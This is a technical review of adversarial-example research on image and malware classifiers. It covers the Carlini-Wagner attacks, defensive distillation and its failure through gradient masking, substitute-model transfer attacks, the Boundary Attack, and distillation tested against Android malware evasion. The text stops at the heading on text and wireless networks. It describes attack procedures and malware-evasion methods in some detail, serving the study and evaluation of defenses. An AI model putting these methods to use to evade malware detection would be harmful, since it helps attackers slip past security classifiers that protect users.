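| L0, random class | MNIST | 16 | 45 (JSMA-F) |
| L0, random class | CIFAR-10 | 13 | 58 (JSMA-Z) |
| L∞, random class | MNIST | 0.16 | 0.19 (iterative gradient sign) |
| L∞, random class | CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.014 (iterative gradient sign) |

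The improvement is large for L2 and L0 but small for L∞. For the easiest target class on CIFAR-10, the iterative gradient sign method found slightly closer examples, with an L∞ distance of 0.0078 compared with 0.0092 for the new attack, although Carlini and Wagner write that their attacks did better in every comparison.

Carlini and Wagner also attacked Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier. The JSMA couldn't run on it because each step would have had to search about 2³⁶ pairs of values. The new L0 attack always reached its target, changing 410 pixels on average when the target class was random. They also claim that flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel can produce any desired label. That flip changes a pixel by one brightness level, or about 0.004, which matches the average L∞ distortion for untargeted attacks. Random targets needed 0.006 and the hardest ones 0.01, so the claim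 is too strong for a typical targeted attack.

The better results required more computation. The L2 and L∞ attacks typically took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier ones, apart from the iterative gradient sign method, which was about 10 times faster than the new L∞ attack. No attack took more than a few minutes per image, which is a short time for an attacker or for someone testing a defense once.

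### The loss in current evaluations

Researchers still use the logit difference, often without the rest of the 2016 attack. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) lists it as one of three losses that most gradient attacks now use. It also distinguishes attacks that look for the smallest successful change, as the original L2 attack does, from attacks that do as much damage as possible within a fixed limit. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, includes the original attack alongside DeepFool for L2 testing. Many other evaluations use the loss in PGD with a fixed L∞ limit, where there is no distance term and so no c to choose.

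*CARD* (2026), which trains small robust classifiers with the help of larger ones, gives an example of how much the logit-difference loss can strengthen an attack. One of the larger networks, trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, kept 57.67% accuracy under 20 steps of standard PGD. With the logit-difference loss and the same number and size of steps, its accuracy was 54.99%. AutoAttack, the ensemble of four attacks that Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, reduced it to 53.77%. On this network, changing the loss accounts for more than two thirds of the difference between PGD and AutoAttack, which requires much more computation.

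The name "C&W" in a table of results can therefore refer to quite different procedures. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), for instance, reports C&W results under an L∞ limit, next to PGD and AutoAttack. Even implementations of the same attack can give significantly different results, as Cinà and colleagues found when they tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which summarizes that work, advises checking an implementation before using it to measure robustness.

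The loss also has a weakness. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) credits it with avoiding the exponentials that cause underflow, but points out that it discards some of the logits. At any moment it uses only the logits of the target class, or the correct class in an untargeted attack, and that class's strongest rival. A third class that is almost as strong contributes nothing to the gradient until it overtakes that rival. Yu and colleagues prefer a cross-entropy loss that first rescales the logits, and report stronger attacks with it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

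## What the Carlini-Wagner attacks found on distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the two networks from the 2015 paper, distilled them at T = 100, and ran their three attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. Each attack reached its target class every time, while all the earlier attacks they tried failed.

Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful no matter how much it changed the image. Even redrawing a 2 as a 7 would count, so the 100% success rate doesn't prove much without the distortions. The table gives the average distortion when the target was a random wrong class.

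| Dataset and distance | Undistilled | Distilled, T = 100 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| MNIST, L0 | 16 | 19 | 19% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, L0 | 13 | 15 | 15% |

The L0 results allow a fairly direct check of the 2015 paper's robustness estimate, which was the average number of pixels the JSMA changed to reach the easiest wrong class. Distillation raised that average by 790% on MNIST. With the new L0 attack, the same average rose from 8.5 pixels to 10, or 18%. The hardest class took 36 pixels on average, about a third of the 112 that the 2015 evaluation allowed. On CIFAR-10 the hardest class took 29 pixels, or at most 87 color values, which is also within the original limit.

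Other groups confirmed that gradient attacks work on distilled networks. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) tested the L2 attack and its own attack on networks distilled at 11 temperatures, and both reached random targets in at least 99.9% of attempts. *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reported 100% success with a different white-box method, the ε-neighborhood attack.

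### How much value is "almost no value"?

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. Their L0 and L2 attacks did slightly worse on distilled networks than on undistilled ones, and their L∞ attack did about the same. This fairly describes the MNIST results, but on CIFAR-10 the L2 and L∞ distortions rose by about 80%, and for the hardest target class the L∞ distortion doubled from 0.019 to 0.038.

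The verdict is easier to defend in absolute terms. An L∞ distortion of 0.013 is about 3 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, and 0.023 is about 6. Both are hard to see. Evaluations on CIFAR-10 commonly let an attacker change each pixel by 8/255, or about 0.031. That limit is above the distilled network's average distortion for a random target but below its average for the hardest target, so a test using it would probably show some benefit from distillation against the most difficult targeted attacks.

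In the first version of the paper, from August 2016, Carlini and Wagner reported different numbers and judged distillation less harshly. They tested it only on MNIST, with a slightly different architecture from the one in the 2015 paper. Distillation raised the average distortion from 1.51 to 1.84 for L2, from 22.3 to 31.4 pixels for L0, and from 0.14 to 0.34 for L∞. They wrote that it had added "at least some security", though far less than its authors had argued.

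The L∞ increase shrank from over 140% in the first version to 13% in the revised one. The change of architecture may partly explain this, but the attack also changed. The first description of the L∞ attack doesn't mention the search for the weight c that the revised attack uses. Without that search, the attack would add unnecessary distortion on a distilled network. If the first attack did lack the search, much of the robustness reported in the first version came from the attack's settings.

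### A probable misprint

One figure in the revised paper is almost certainly wrong, although the version in the conference proceedings has it too. For the easiest target class on CIFAR-10, the paper gives an average L∞ distortion of 0.002 on the distilled network, compared with 0.0092 on the undistilled one. This would mean that distillation made the network more than four times easier to fool, contrary to the other results.

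The paper's L2 results contradict an average L∞ distortion of 0.002 on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, so its L2 distortion can be at most √3072, or about 55, times its L∞ distortion, which is the largest change to any one value. Images with an average L∞ distortion of 0.002 would therefore have an average L2 distortion of at most 0.11. The L2 attack, which searches for the smallest L2 distortion, averaged 0.36 for the easiest class, so it would have had to miss images less than a third as far from the originals.

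An average change of 0.002 is also too small for stored images, whose color values can't change by less than 1/255, or about 0.004. For the average to be that low, about half the images would have to need no change. That is possible only for images the network already misclassifies, and networks of this design misclassify about 20% of CIFAR-10 images.

The intended figure may have been 0.02, roughly double the undistilled value, as with the other CIFAR-10 results for L2 and L∞. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested a similar pair of CIFAR-10 networks with an untargeted iterative gradient sign attack and found an average L∞ distortion of 0.018 without distillation and 0.024 with it.

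### Temperature and distance

The 2015 paper's most persuasive result was that the JSMA's success rate fell as the training temperature rose. Carlini and Wagner repeated this experiment on MNIST, training networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The success rate of their own JSMA implementation also fell rapidly. But the average L2 distance to an adversarial example, measured by their L2 attack with random targets, had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

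The L2 attack did not need larger changes at higher temperatures, as it would have if raising the temperature had protected the network by moving adversarial examples further away. This is the most direct evidence that the higher temperature weakened the JSMA without strengthening the network, because only T varied. A comparison between a distilled and an undistilled network changes several things at once, including the labels and the number of training runs.

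Each measured distance is only an upper bound on the true distance, so if the L2 attack had become less effective as T rose, the measured distances would have grown. A real gain in robustness could have stayed hidden only if the attack had become better at finding close examples by just enough to cancel the gain, and larger logits give no reason to expect that.

The experiment used only about 20 networks. With so few, a measured correlation of −0.05 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4, which rules out a strong trend but not a weak one. The experiment also covered only MNIST, where distillation had the smaller effect on L2 distance.

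Chen and colleagues supply the missing CIFAR-10 data. Their elastic-net attack uses the same logit-difference loss, but adds a penalty on the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute pixel changes:

minimize c·f(x′) + β·‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖²

After each gradient step, the attack shrinks every pixel's change by β and restores the original value of any pixel whose change is no larger than β. This concentrates the distortion in fewer pixels. With β = 0, the objective is that of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, which they ran for comparison on 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset. Its average L2 distortions for random targets were:

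| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Undistilled | 1.972 | 0.392 |
| 1 | 1.938 | 0.358 |
| 10 | 2.183 | 0.445 |
| 20 | 2.111 | 0.534 |
| 30 | 2.083 | 0.554 |
| 40 | 2.164 | 0.528 |
| 50 | 2.111 | 0.559 |
| 60 | 2.247 | 0.554 |
| 70 | 1.961 | 0.571 |
| 80 | 2.062 | 0.571 |
| 90 | 2.256 | 0.606 |
| 100 | 2.300 | 0.614 |

On MNIST the distances go up and down with no clear pattern. The network distilled at T = 70 was no harder to fool than the undistilled one. The correlation between distance and temperature is 0.46, which could easily arise by chance with 11 networks.

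The MNIST finding that temperature has no effect on distance doesn't hold on CIFAR-10, where the correlation between the two is 0.85. Every CIFAR-10 network distilled at T = 10 or above took more distortion to fool than the undistilled network, and most of the increase had occurred by T = 20.

The finding that a higher distillation temperature doesn't increase the distortion an attack needs may not hold for every distance measure on MNIST. When Chen and colleagues used the elastic-net attack and kept the adversarial image with the smallest L1 distortion, the average L1 distortion rose from 14.0 at T = 1 to 18.4 at T = 100, and its correlation with temperature was 0.82. This increase of about a third is still far smaller than the drop in the JSMA's success rate under distillation.

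### Is the remaining robustness real?

Three groups measured L2 distortion with the Carlini-Wagner attack and random targets, on networks they had trained separately:

| Group | MNIST, undistilled | MNIST, T = 100 | CIFAR-10, undistilled | CIFAR-10, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Chen and colleagues | 1.972 | 2.300 | 0.392 | 0.614 |
| Weng and colleagues | 2.005 | 2.240 | 0.372 | 0.624 |

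(Weng and colleagues don't specify the temperature in their main description, but their distilled networks follow the same procedure.)

The increase is 12% to 25% on MNIST and 57% to 82% on CIFAR-10. It could come from chance differences between trained networks, from attack settings that suit ordinary logits better than enlarged ones, or from a real effect of the training.

On MNIST, chance could plausibly explain the difference between distilled and undistilled networks. In the temperature experiment by Chen and colleagues, the average distance fell by 13% between T = 60 and T = 70, then rose by 15% between T = 70 and T = 90. These swings are about as large as the difference itself. The direction of the difference also depends on the attack. Weng and colleagues found that distillation lowered the average L∞ distortion on MNIST from 0.264 to 0.238 when they used the iterative gradient sign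 method with random targets.

Chance can't plausibly explain the CIFAR-10 results. Above T = 20, networks at neighboring temperatures differed by no more than about 6%, and all three groups found a large increase.

The attack's settings are harder to rule out as a factor. The L2 attack searches for c separately on each image, so scaling up the logits by a constant factor shouldn't affect its results much. But distilled networks seem harder to attack for reasons beyond the scale of their logits. Weng and colleagues normally ran the iterative gradient sign method for 50 steps. To succeed on every image, they needed 250 steps on the distilled CIFAR-10 network and 500 on the distilled MNIST network.

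The first version of Carlini and Wagner's paper reports that, for the one-step attack, the gradient's sign was often 10 standard deviations better than a random direction on undistilled networks, but only 1 standard deviation better on a distilled network. They made this comparison while discussing why the attack still failed after they divided the logits by T, but they don't make clear whether the gradient came from the rescaled loss. If it did, the gradient at the original image was a poor guide to the nearest adversarial example, and an attack with too few steps could overestimate the distance to it.

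Weng and colleagues devised a measurement called CLEVER that can help here because it doesn't rely on an attack. It is based on the gap g between the logits of the predicted class and another class. If g never changes faster than a rate L near an image, closing the gap requires changing the image by at least g/L. Like the earlier estimate g/‖∇g‖, this ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, but it uses the steepest slope in the region around the image instead of the slope at the image.

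Nobody can check every point in the region, so CLEVER estimates L, the steepest slope there, from random samples. It draws 500 batches of 1,024 points, keeps the steepest slope in each batch, and fits a distribution to these maximums to estimate L. For random targets on CIFAR-10, the estimated L2 bound rose from 0.146 without distillation to 0.307 with it. On MNIST it rose only from 1.227 to 1.340.

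Weng and colleagues concluded that distillation makes networks more resilient. The agreement between the attack and CLEVER on CIFAR-10 supports this conclusion, since a badly tuned optimizer wouldn't affect CLEVER. The CLEVER score is still an estimate, though, and it will be too high if random sampling misses small, steep regions near the image.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) provides bounds that don't depend on sampling. The method applies to networks whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Where a unit's input could have either sign, the method encloses its output between two straight lines. It then calculates the worst possible logit gap for a given distortion and searches for the largest distortion at which the predicted class is guaranteed to keep the highest logit, so no attack can succeed within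 that distance.

On fully connected MNIST networks, distillation at T = 100 raised the certified L∞ distance by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.6, in one case from 0.018 to 0.027. Adversarial training raised it to 0.147.

These guarantees are sound, but the increase doesn't prove that adversarial examples moved further away, because the bounds are loose. For an undefended network with three layers and 1,024 units per hidden layer, the certified distance was 0.022, and the closest examples an attack found were at 0.148 on average. The true distance to the nearest adversarial example lies between the two. Distillation might have increased that distance, or it might have produced weights for which the straight-line approximation is tighter.

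The evidence favors a small real effect on CIFAR-10 and leaves the question open on MNIST. The cause is less clear. Soft labels may be the cause, but they brought no benefit at the ordinary temperature of T = 1, where the CIFAR-10 network that Chen and colleagues distilled was slightly easier to fool than the undistilled one. Raising T makes the labels softer but also slows training, and a network that has fitted its training images less closely may have smoother boundaries between classes. Separating these explanations would require training a single network at T = 100 on hard labels and measuring its distance to adversarial examples with the same L2 attack. None of the three groups included such a network in its comparison.

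## Attacks that use no gradient from the defended network, 2016 to 2018

The attacks that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016 differentiate the distilled network's logits, so comparing the sizes of the perturbations they find on two networks assumes that the optimizer works equally well on both. An attack that uses no derivatives of the defended network avoids this assumption. If such an attack succeeds, the distilled network still has adversarial examples, and the 2015 attacks failed only because they couldn't find them.

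The scale of the logits doesn't affect attacks that use only the predicted class. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, so multiplying every logit by 100 changes none of the answers the attacker receives. Attacks that use the probabilities are more sensitive to scale. They estimate the gradient by changing pixels slightly and measuring how the probabilities change, and on a saturated network the rounded probabilities often don't change at all.

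### A substitute trained on the network's answers

Papernot, McDaniel, Goodfellow and others described an attack based on labels in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Their attacker can send images to a network and see the label of each, but doesn't know its weights, architecture or training data. The attacker trains a substitute network to imitate it:

1. Collect a small set of suitable images, such as ten of each digit.
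2. Choose an architecture that suits the task.
3. Send the images to the target network and record the labels.
4. Train the substitute on these images and labels.
5. Make new images from the existing ones, add them to the set, and return to step 3.

Each new image comes from an existing image x with the label y that the target gave it:

x_new = x + λ · sign(∂F_y/∂x)

F_y is the substitute's output for class y, and λ is a step size, usually 0.1. The step moves the image in a direction that changes the substitute's output quickly, where another label from the target is most informative. Each round doubles the number of images. Papernot and his coauthors also tried sending the target random noise, but substitutes trained on those labels learned nothing useful.

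The attacker then runs FGSM or the JSMA on the substitute, whose gradients are all available, and sends the altered images to the target. The attack works if the target also misclassifies these images.

They tried this on a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained for them and hosted online. Six rounds expanded 100 training images to 6,400, and the resulting substitute classified 81.20% of the test digits correctly. MetaMind's network was about 95% accurate on ordinary digits, but it misclassified 84.24% of the FGSM images made on the substitute at ε = 0.3. A second substitute, which started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, classified fewer than half the test digits correctly. MetaMind's network still misclassified 83.08% of the adversarial examples made on this substitute, so a substitute evidently doesn't have to be accurate to be useful to an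 attacker.

These attacks needed fairly large changes to the inputs. With the first substitute, the misclassification rate was only 14.86% at ε = 0.1 and 50.28% at ε = 0.2.

To find out why the examples transfer, the researchers compared the signs of the loss gradients on substitutes and on a target network of their own. The signs would agree about half the time for unrelated networks, but they agreed more often on pixels near the center of the image, where the digits are. FGSM uses only these signs, so it changes an image in similar ways for both networks.

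### The test on distilled networks

The same paper applies the attack to MNIST networks distilled at T = 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when it used the distilled network's own gradient, as in Papernot and McDaniel's July report, but succeeded at all three temperatures when it used a substitute model's gradient.

The direct attack and the substitute attack used the same formula and differed only in which network supplied the gradient. One step could therefore reach adversarial examples, even though the direct attack failed to find them. The substitute learned from the distilled network's labels, but it trained in the ordinary way and its logits were of ordinary size, so its gradients were usable.

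The test is less informative about how close the adversarial examples are to the original images, because on digits FGSM usually needs an ε well above 0.18, the average L∞ distortion that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed on a distilled network.

The paper also tests adversarial training, and a network trained on FGSM examples at ε = 0.3 resisted the transferred images. Because transfer can fail against a defense, its success against distilled networks is more informative.

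### The term "gradient masking"

This paper introduced the term "gradient masking" for defenses that deprive attackers of useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. Four of its six authors, including the lead author, Nicolas Papernot, also wrote the 2015 defense paper.

The paper first appeared in February 2016, but the test came later. An early version left defenses out of scope and listed distillation among the existing methods for making networks robust. Papernot and colleagues cite the result in their November 2016 survey, *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, so the test must date from between February and November. It may have come before or after Carlini and Wagner's first attack in July.

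The survey concludes that an attacker can use examples transferred from a substitute to evade any defense that interferes with the methods for constructing adversarial examples but doesn't correct the network's wrong predictions. For Papernot and his colleagues, who proposed defensive distillation, this was a considerable retreat from their argument that it opened no new line of attack.

The conclusion is slightly too strong as a universal rule. Transfer works only if the substitute and the target misclassify the same inputs, and a network could have many adversarial examples that fool no substitute. Failed transfer therefore doesn't prove that a defense has removed the network's adversarial examples.

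The survey attributes the missing gradients to smoothing around the training images, whereas Carlini and Wagner attributed them to enlarged logits. Both explanations predict that transfer attacks will succeed, so transfer results can't show which one is correct.

Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, illustrated gradient masking with a thought experiment. Suppose a classifier's output for a photograph is "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". Small changes to the photograph shift these numbers slightly, so an attacker can see how to make "cat" more likely. Now suppose the owner changes the program to output only the word "airplane". Small changes no longer have a visible effect, so the gradient is gone. But the program still gives every image the same label as before, including the adversarial images that it mistakes for cats.

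A network distilled at T = 100 is close to a classifier that returns only labels, because its output is often so saturated that an attacker learns little more than the label from it.

Goodfellow and Papernot concluded that distillation and adversarial training both mask gradients by accident. In the same post, they also described a distilled network as more robust to FGSM and the JSMA. The two statements are compatible only if "robust to an attack" simply means that the attack fails.

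### High-confidence examples

Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples on an ordinary network and transferred them to the defended one, without training a substitute on the defended network's labels. To push the examples well past the ordinary network's decision boundary, they required the target class's logit to exceed every other logit by at least a margin κ.

The first test used two ordinary digit networks, each trained on half of the MNIST training images. The share of examples that transferred rose roughly linearly with κ and was close to 100% at κ = 20. When the second network was instead distilled at T = 100, the share reached 100% only at κ = 40.

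The attack may have needed twice the κ because the distilled network's boundaries are further from the images, which would be a real gain in robustness. The boundaries may instead be no further away but differ more in shape or direction from those of an ordinary network, so that examples need a larger margin to cross both. The difference could also be due to chance, because the comparison involves very few networks. The distilled network's larger logits can't explain it, because the attacker measures κ on the ordinary network, and an example transfers whenever it changes the distilled network's label, whatever the size of that network's logits.

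Distances help to put the factor of two in perspective. Chen and colleagues repeated the transfer to a distilled MNIST network at T = 100 and recorded how much the images had changed. These are their results for the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack:

| κ | Success, easiest class | L2 distortion, easiest class | Success, random class | L2 distortion, random class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4% | 1.10 | 1.1% | 1.03 |
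| 10 | 42.2% | 2.03 | 6.5% | 2.00 |
| 20 | 92.9% | 2.67 | 44.4% | 3.32 |
| 30 | 99.8% | 2.83 | 78.1% | 4.15 |
| 40 | 100% | 3.26 | 87.4% | 4.98 |
| 50 | 100% | 3.89 | 80.6% | 5.64 |

The distortions are averages over successful transfers, so the rows don't cover exactly the same images. For the easiest class, where nearly all the examples transferred at both settings, doubling κ from 20 to 40 raised the distortion by 22%. An attack that needs twice the κ therefore doesn't need twice the distance. The difference Carlini and Wagner found is compatible with the modest increase in distance measured with direct attacks on MNIST, but doesn't confirm that increase. Chen and colleagues didn't transfer examples between two ordinary networks, so their results don't establish how much of the required κ is due to distillation.

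Transfer also requires more distortion than attacking a network directly when its weights are available. With a random target, the examples that transferred at κ = 40 had an average L2 distortion of 4.98, equivalent to turning 25 black pixels white, compared with 2.30 for a direct attack on the distilled network.

Success for random targets peaked at κ = 40 and then fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that the optimizer often can't reach such a large lead even on the undefended network, so there is no adversarial example to transfer. Their elastic-net attack did better, succeeding 98.6% of the time at κ = 50. The iterative gradient sign method, which has no κ and stops near the decision boundary, succeeded less than 2% of the time.

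It isn't clear why Chen and colleagues' best result with the Carlini-Wagner attack was 87.4% when Carlini and Wagner reported 100%. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 optimization steps per run, a tenth of the original default, and Carlini and Wagner don't specify whether their 100% required the distilled network to output the chosen class. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports another repetition of the transfer experiment, using an optimizer that splits the problem into simpler parts. The resulting examples rarely transferred at small κ, but at κ = 50 nearly 98% of those with random targets did.

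### The Boundary Attack

A random search can find close adversarial examples without a substitute. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the defended network's predicted class. Most earlier attacks start from the original image and move away until the label changes. This one starts far away, with an image that already has a wrong label, and moves closer:

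1. Choose a starting image. In an untargeted attack, this is random noise that the network doesn't assign to the correct class. In a targeted attack, it is any image that the network assigns to the target class.
2. Take a small random step sideways, staying at the same distance from the original image.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step toward the original.
4. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong. Otherwise, discard it and try another random step.

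The result is a random walk along the decision boundary. At a small enough scale the boundary looks flat, so a random sideways step from an image almost on it is about equally likely to end on either side. The attack therefore shortens its sideways steps when far fewer than half of them keep the wrong label, and lengthens them when half or more do.

The attack similarly adjusts the length of its steps toward the original according to how often they succeed. These steps have to shrink as the image gets closer, and the attack ends when their length approaches zero.

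Random search requires many queries. On ResNet-50, a large ImageNet classifier, the Boundary Attack ran the network about 1.2 million times per image, while the Carlini-Wagner attack ran it 16,000 times and computed as many gradients. An attacker who only wants a change too small to notice can stop the Boundary Attack much earlier.

Brendel and colleagues ran the untargeted attack on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from Carlini and Wagner's work, with and without distillation. Their score is the median squared L2 distortion divided by the number of input values. Multiplying it by that number (784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10) and taking the square root gives an ordinary L2 distance:

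| Network | Reported score | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undistilled | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.68 |
| MNIST, distilled | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.81 |
| CIFAR-10, undistilled | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.20 |

FGSM failed on both distilled networks, while the Boundary Attack found adversarial examples close to the original images.

On MNIST, distillation raised the Boundary Attack's distance by 8%, which is too little to interpret because the attack's walk doesn't always find the nearest adversarial example. On the undistilled MNIST network, for example, its distance was 28% higher than the Carlini-Wagner attack's median of 1.31.

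On CIFAR-10 the distance rose by about 52%. The attack was more precise on this dataset, finding slightly closer examples on the undistilled network than the Carlini-Wagner attack did (0.13 compared with 0.15). The increase is further evidence that distillation made CIFAR-10 networks a little harder to fool, and the scale of the logits can't distort this attack's results.

Brendel and colleagues called the distances fairly similar and concluded that distillation doesn't significantly increase robustness. The CIFAR-10 distance is 52% larger with distillation, but both distances are tiny. The root-mean-square change per color value is about 0.6 of a brightness step without distillation and 0.9 with it, on a scale of 255 steps.

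## The revised defense of 2017 and later uses of the original

In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (May 2017), Papernot and McDaniel accepted that attackers can evade the original defense, either with adversarial examples made on an undefended substitute model or with Carlini and Wagner's optimization attacks. They attributed the success of the optimization attacks to gradient masking, and proposed a revised defense meant to deal with both kinds of attack.

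### The new training procedure

The revision drops the high temperature. Both networks are trained and run at T = 1, so no change in temperature inflates the logits. The second network still learns from labels derived from the first, but these labels now include the first network's uncertainty about each image.

To measure uncertainty, Papernot and McDaniel used dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen units during training. They left it on after training and ran each training image through the first network N = 20 times. Each pass used a different random selection of units and so gave slightly different logits. The uncertainty is the variance of the logits, summed over the classes:

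σ(x) = (1/N) Σₘ Σⱼ (zⱼᵐ(x) − z̄ⱼ(x))²

Here zⱼᵐ is the logit of class j in pass m, and z̄ⱼ is its average over all the passes.

The second network has one extra output, an outlier class for inputs it should reject. The label of a training image assigns these values:

- correct class: 1 − α·σ(x)/σ_max
- outlier class: α·σ(x)/σ_max
- every other class: 0

σ_max is the largest uncertainty on any training image, and α was 0.9. An image with half the maximum uncertainty gets 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for the outlier class. The most uncertain image gets 0.1 and 0.9, so the network learns to reject it even though it is genuine. Papernot and McDaniel wanted the network to treat inputs far from the training data in the same way. The labels no longer contain any information about which digits resemble each other, although the 2015 paper had credited that information with much of the protection.

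They expected the outlier class to help against large changes to an image. For smaller changes, they added a penalty on the logits to the training loss, which the paper prints as

−γ · max(max_{j≠l,n} zⱼ − z_l, κ)

where l is the correct class, n is the outlier class, γ = 0.0005 and κ = 40. This can't be what they intended. The printed term is constant unless a wrong digit's logit leads by more than 40, and in that case minimizing it would increase the lead. The intended penalty was probably γ · max(max_{j≠l,n} zⱼ − z_l, −κ), which trains the network to raise the correct logit above those of the other digits until it leads by 40.

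If so, the penalty encourages large logit gaps, which caused the original defense's vanishing gradients. At T = 1, a gap of 40 gives the runner-up digit a probability of at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. With such a small γ, the network may never have reached that gap, and the paper doesn't report the size of the network's logits.

### Results on MNIST

Papernot and McDaniel tested the revision on a small convolutional network for MNIST. The defended network made 272 errors on the 10,000 test images (97.28% accuracy), compared with 159 (98.41%) for the same architecture without the defense. It rejected fewer than 1% of the genuine images as outliers.

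They ran three white-box attacks: the fast gradient method, the JSMA, and an optimization attack that they credited to Carlini and Wagner and called AdaDelta, after an optimizer. An attack failed if the network recovered the original digit or detected the image as an outlier. On the undefended network, the attacks succeeded 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of the time. The defended network correctly handled a large fraction of the fast gradient and JSMA examples with an L2 distortion below 4. It did worse as the distortion grew, and above a distortion of about 5 the changes began to alter the digits themselves.

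These two attacks are weak evidence, because Carlini and Wagner's more precise attack needed an average L2 distortion below 2 on an undistilled digit network. The fast gradient method is also at a disadvantage here because, without a target, it can raise the loss by pushing an image toward the outlier class, which counts as a detection.

The optimization attack still worked when its own κ (not the 40 used in training) was between 2 and 2.5. Such a narrow range gives little protection against a white-box attacker, who can try several values and keep whichever works.

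The failures outside this range are odd. Carlini and Wagner's attack keeps only images that reach the target class, so if the defended network recovered or detected an image, the optimization had not succeeded. The paper doesn't give the number of optimization steps or the method for choosing the weight c, so better settings might have widened the range.

Papernot and McDaniel then tested whether adversarial examples made on surrogate networks would transfer to the defended network. The surrogates had the same architecture and training data, and some were undefended while others used the revised defense. The misclassification rates were similar to those of the white-box attacks, although the defended network detected somewhat more of the transferred examples as outliers. Papernot and McDaniel concluded that the revised defense was less likely to suffer from gradient masking.

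The comparison is evidence that the revised defense doesn't share the original's weakness of stopping direct attacks but not transferred ones. It can't rule out gradient masking entirely, because the rates would also be similar if all three attacks missed close adversarial examples on both the surrogates and the defended network. This is a particular concern with the defended surrogates, whose gradients may have the same defects as the defended network's.

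Similar success rates for white-box and transfer attacks are a mild warning sign that the white-box attacks may be making poor use of the network's weights. A white-box attacker can do everything a transfer attacker can, and should usually do much better, as Chen and colleagues did against the original defense.

Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation of the revised defense preliminary. *Adversarial Patterns* (2022), a paper on Android malware, describes the revision as a response to the original's failure against Carlini's attacks. But researchers who tried distillation on malware, text and wireless signals generally used the original procedure or something close to it.

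### Malware detection

Grosse, Papernot and colleagues tested distillation in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (June 2016), a month before Carlini and Wagner's first attack. They used DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious. DREBIN describes each app by 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions the app requests.

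Their attack was a version of the JSMA. At each step, it computed the derivative of the "benign" probability with respect to each feature and added the feature with the largest derivative. To keep the malware working, the attack could only add features, up to a limit of 20, and only ones that an app declares in its manifest file. It fooled the undefended network about 64% of the time. Distillation reduced this to around 40%, with a low of 38.5%, but the distilled network also missed more unaltered malware.

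The attack was not adapted to the defense. With only two classes, saturation shrinks the derivatives for all features by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which feature the attack chooses. Larger logits alone can stop the attack only if this factor rounds to zero. If it does, the algorithm finds no feature with a positive derivative and reports failure. Computing the derivatives from the logits would have shown whether the distilled network was really harder to fool.

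In December 2017, well after the Carlini-Wagner attacks, distillation still looked effective in a much larger test. *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models* (Stokes, Wang and colleagues, 2017) used more than 2.3 million files and recorded each file's behavior in an emulator. The attacks switched one feature on or off at a time, following either the Jacobian's ranking or a random order. Distillation at T = 10 greatly reduced the attacks' success rate and ranked second among three defenses, behind a group of networks that decide by majority vote.

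Stokes and colleagues explained this with the 2015 argument that a high temperature smooths the network. None of their attacks used the logits or divided them by T, and they didn't cite Carlini and Wagner.

In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, Podschwadt and Takabi (2019) also distilled at T = 10 but got nearly the opposite result. They ran twelve attacks, including those of Stokes and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of malware that evaded detection in some of these tests, apparently on their smaller dataset of 398 Android apps.

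| Attack | Undefended | Distilled | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 12.0% | 2.7% |
| JSMA | 100% | 100% | 27.5% |
| Repeated gradient sign steps, rounded | 100% | 100% | 7.8% |
| Bit gradient ascent | 11.7% | 100% | 3.9% |
| MalGAN | 77.1% | 95.8% | 62.5% |

(Bit gradient ascent switches on every feature whose derivative is large enough compared with the whole gradient. MalGAN trains a second network to disguise malware.)

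These attacks were not adapted to distillation either, so this network's gradients must have remained usable. The test set had only about 50 malicious apps, but the attacks succeeded 100% of the time, so distillation probably gave little protection. On DREBIN, the distilled network classified every benign app as malware, so there was no point in attacking it.

### Text and wireless networks

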